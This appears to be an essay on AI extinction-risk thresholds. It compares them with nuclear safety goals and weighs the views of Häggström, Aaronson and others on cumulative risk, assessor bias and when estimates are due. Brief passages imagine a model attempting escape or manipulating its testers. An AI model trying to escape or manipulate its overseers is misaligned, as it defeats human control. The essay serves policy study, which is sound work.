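Stuart Russell, who helped plan the Singapore Consensus, has often compared AI with nuclear power in talks and interviews. He argues that society should demand a far lower probability of human extinction from AI than it accepts for a nuclear meltdown, because the harm would be much greater.

How much lower depends on what the two dangers should have in common. One option is to give them the same expected number of deaths. Suppose a reactor just meets the benchmark of one in 10,000, one meltdown in ten leads to a large release, and a large release kills 3,400 people, as Brookhaven estimated in 1957. The expected toll is

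1/10,000 × 1/10 × 3,400 = 0.034 deaths per year

An event that killed eight billion people would have the same expected toll only if its probability were about one in 235 billion per year. No developer could support such a figure, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far larger. A limit at that level would amount to a ban, which a government could pass without requiring a calculation.

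In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung look at how other industries use risk thresholds and consider how AI companies might. A company could apply a threshold directly, by comparing its estimate of the risk with the limit, or indirectly, by using the limit to work out which abilities should trigger which safeguards. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 per year, and a model able to escape would have a 10% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried. The risk would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit. Before training such a model, the company would need safeguards that fail a tenth as often.

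The three recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. Risk estimates could play a more direct part if they became more reliable. The three also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to choose the limits. Using risk thresholds indirectly seems the most practical of the proposals, and it resembles how the NRC uses its benchmark. But the company in the example still had to guess the 10% and the 1%.

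### A risk imposed on everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He thinks a company releasing a very advanced model has even more reason for restraint, because the probability of disaster is unknown, everyone alive could die, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

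Even a very small probability implies a large expected toll when the event would kill everyone:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

A risk of one in a million per year therefore means about 8,000 expected deaths a year. At the reactor benchmark of one in 10,000, the figure would be 800,000. Häggström applies the one-in-a-million calculation to a single release and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses" for one product.

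Häggström doesn't think multiplying the probability by the number of deaths settles the question, because the argument resembles Pascal's wager. Including future generations makes the problem worse. With Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a one-in-a-million risk has an expected toll of 10 billion deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can imply trillions of deaths, and a standard that strict would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström now leaves future generations out of his case because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

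A risk that looks negligible to each person can still cause many deaths if enough people bear it. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its safety goals, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 per year. The 0.1% rule limits the extra risk to a reactor's neighbours to a thousandth of that, or about 1 in 2 million per year. Few people live near any one reactor, but a superintelligence could endanger everyone on Earth. If everyone faced the permitted risk, about 4,000 people would be expected to die each year.

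The NRC therefore has a second goal for society as a whole, which compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity. An equivalent for AI might compare superintelligence with weaker systems that could deliver many of the same benefits. In 1980 the advisory committee also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Any such weighting would make the limit for extinction stricter still.

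Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. No large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an arrangement people can't opt out of shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A published estimate would help, because people can't meaningfully accept a risk that nobody has described to them. But voters in a United States election would be only a small fraction of the people at risk.

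### The cost of waiting

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. In 2023 he proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI development that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reasoning is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them.

Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 3% chance of extinction this century, and that AI would reduce this to 1% if it didn't itself destroy us. If p is the risk from AI, building it makes survival no less likely as long as

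p + (1 − p) × 1% ≤ 3%

This gives a limit of about 2%. The argument therefore depends on how large the other dangers are and how much AI would reduce them. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, which is too low to justify a 2% risk in this way. The specialists' median was 6%, about half of it from AI, so AI would have to remove most of the other half to justify the same risk.

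Aaronson also compares building advanced AI with not building it, whereas a release limit might only delay it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one death in 100, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. That is the same expected toll as a 1-in-13,000 chance of killing everyone. If it could prevent half of all deaths, the equivalent risk would be about 0.4%.

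Even if we are very hopeful about what AI could do for medicine, delaying a release by a year would save lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. But if the risk was only one in a million, a year's delay to remove it would cause more deaths than it prevented, at least if future generations don't count. This is a serious argument against setting the limit extremely low. Supporters of a limit also need to show that developers would use the extra time to reduce the risk. If a less careful company released its system first, waiting might achieve nothing or do harm.

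Häggström doesn't give a number for his Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He also says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small. He doesn't explain how he calculated the 10%, so readers who disagree with it have no calculation to check.

### Why a limit on each release is not enough

Aaronson's 2% applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because extinction would then be more likely than not after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). A much stricter limit also adds up. If ten developers each release four models a year for five years, that makes 200 releases. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, the chance of at least one loss of control is

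1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

if the risks are independent. A shared flaw could make the total lower, but a regulator couldn't count on that.

Reactors have the same problem. If 100 reactors all ran at the benchmark, one core would be damaged every century on average. A limit per reactor makes sense because a country can survive that and improve its other reactors afterwards, but such a limit makes less sense for losing control of an AI system, which might not allow a second attempt.

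A regulator could instead limit the total risk from all releases. To keep the total from 200 independent releases below 1%, each would have to stay below about 1 in 20,000. Someone would then have to divide the allowance among companies and decide what happens if early releases use it up. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported a principle that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of any objective. An AI regulator could similarly cap each developer's share. It would also need to count updates, or a company could split one risky release into several that each met the limit.

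A total limit works only if one authority can count every release, including those in other countries. A national regulator could enforce its own limit perfectly and still not control the total, which is a good reason to want the international agreement Tegmark hopes for.

### Who would do the calculation

The developer knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from a low estimate of the risk. Häggström suggests four reasons why companies continue despite the danger: they think someone else will build the technology anyway, they believe humanity will be better off if they build it first, they are confident of solving the safety problem in time, and they face commercial pressure. The first three could bias a company's estimate even if it had no interest in profit.

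A developer could get its estimate under the limit without lying. The earlier chain of four probabilities put the chance of losing control at 1 in 2,500, which would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer halved each of the four, the result would be 1 in 40,000 and the model would pass. An auditor who checked the inputs separately might accept all four, because an honest expert could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A regulator could make this harder by setting cautious default values and allowing lower ones only where the developer had good data.

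Using several independent assessors would help, but the regulator would need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose three teams estimate the risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, and the limit is 1%. The model passes if the regulator uses the median, 0.1%, but fails if it uses the mean, 1.7%. The NRC's policy uses means, which Travers calls the correct choice for comparing risks of death. But under that rule, any one of the three teams could block the release with an estimate above 3%. That may be reasonable when the harm is permanent, but it gives great power to whoever selects the assessors.

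The advisory committee's 1980 proposal would make the outcome less sensitive to such choices. It gave each rule an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. A plant between the two would have to reduce its risk as far as was reasonable for the cost. An AI regulator might, for example, block any model with a risk above 3% and ask for further safeguards in any model between 0.01% and 3%. In the example of the three teams, a regulator using the mean would then ask for more safety work instead of refusing the release.

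Outside assessors also need access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies. A Financial Times column, republished in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, says the evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models.

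Embedded evaluators could see test results and training records that a visiting auditor might never learn about. They could check many of the inputs to a risk calculation, such as how often staff respond to alarms. But as the column describes the role, they wouldn't have to estimate the probability of losing control, and they couldn't stop a release. Their effectiveness would also depend on who hired them and whether they could publish their findings. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff and needs the company's goodwill to stay may find it hard to report a risk high enough to get a product cancelled.

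Amodei also proposes that leading companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Common standards could include the shared method Tegmark wants. According to the column, cynics suspect the companies of wanting to form a cartel, control their regulators or head off outside rules, but societies rightly regulate other industries that can do great damage, such as banking and nuclear energy. The suspicions are a reason for someone other than the companies to set the risk limit and choose the assessors. The United States learned this with nuclear power, where one commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974.

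### Whether release is the right moment

Tegmark wants the calculation before a release, but a company could lose control earlier, during tests like those that led to the hacks of summer 2026. Häggström points out that testing is a kind of deployment, because the testers have to use the model. If the model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be its first targets, so the company would need to rule out that ability before starting the tests designed to detect it.

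Inspectors can examine a finished nuclear plant before it contains any fuel, while a meltdown is still impossible. An AI model has a less clear starting point because it gains its abilities during training, sometimes while it is already using tools. The closest equivalent to loading fuel is probably giving the model internet access, passwords or permission to run programs on important computers. A developer could be required to update its estimate before each of these steps.

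The earliest estimate would be the least reliable because, before training, there is no model to test. The developer has to rely on earlier models and a forecast of how capable the new one will be. The developer could compensate by starting with tight restrictions and loosening them only as evidence accumulates.

The limit would then have to cover all the stages together. Suppose it is 0.1% per model, and a developer estimates a risk of 0.02% in training, 0.05% in testing and internal use, and 0.08% in the first year after release. Each stage is below the limit, but the total is about 0.15%. A regulator that looked only at the release would see 0.08% and approve it.

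Release still needs its own decision, because it can greatly increase the number of copies and users. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also can't take it back. But a rule that applied only to releases would give companies a reason to keep their most capable models for internal use. Those models might design stronger successors, with access to the company's own systems and no outside check on the risk.
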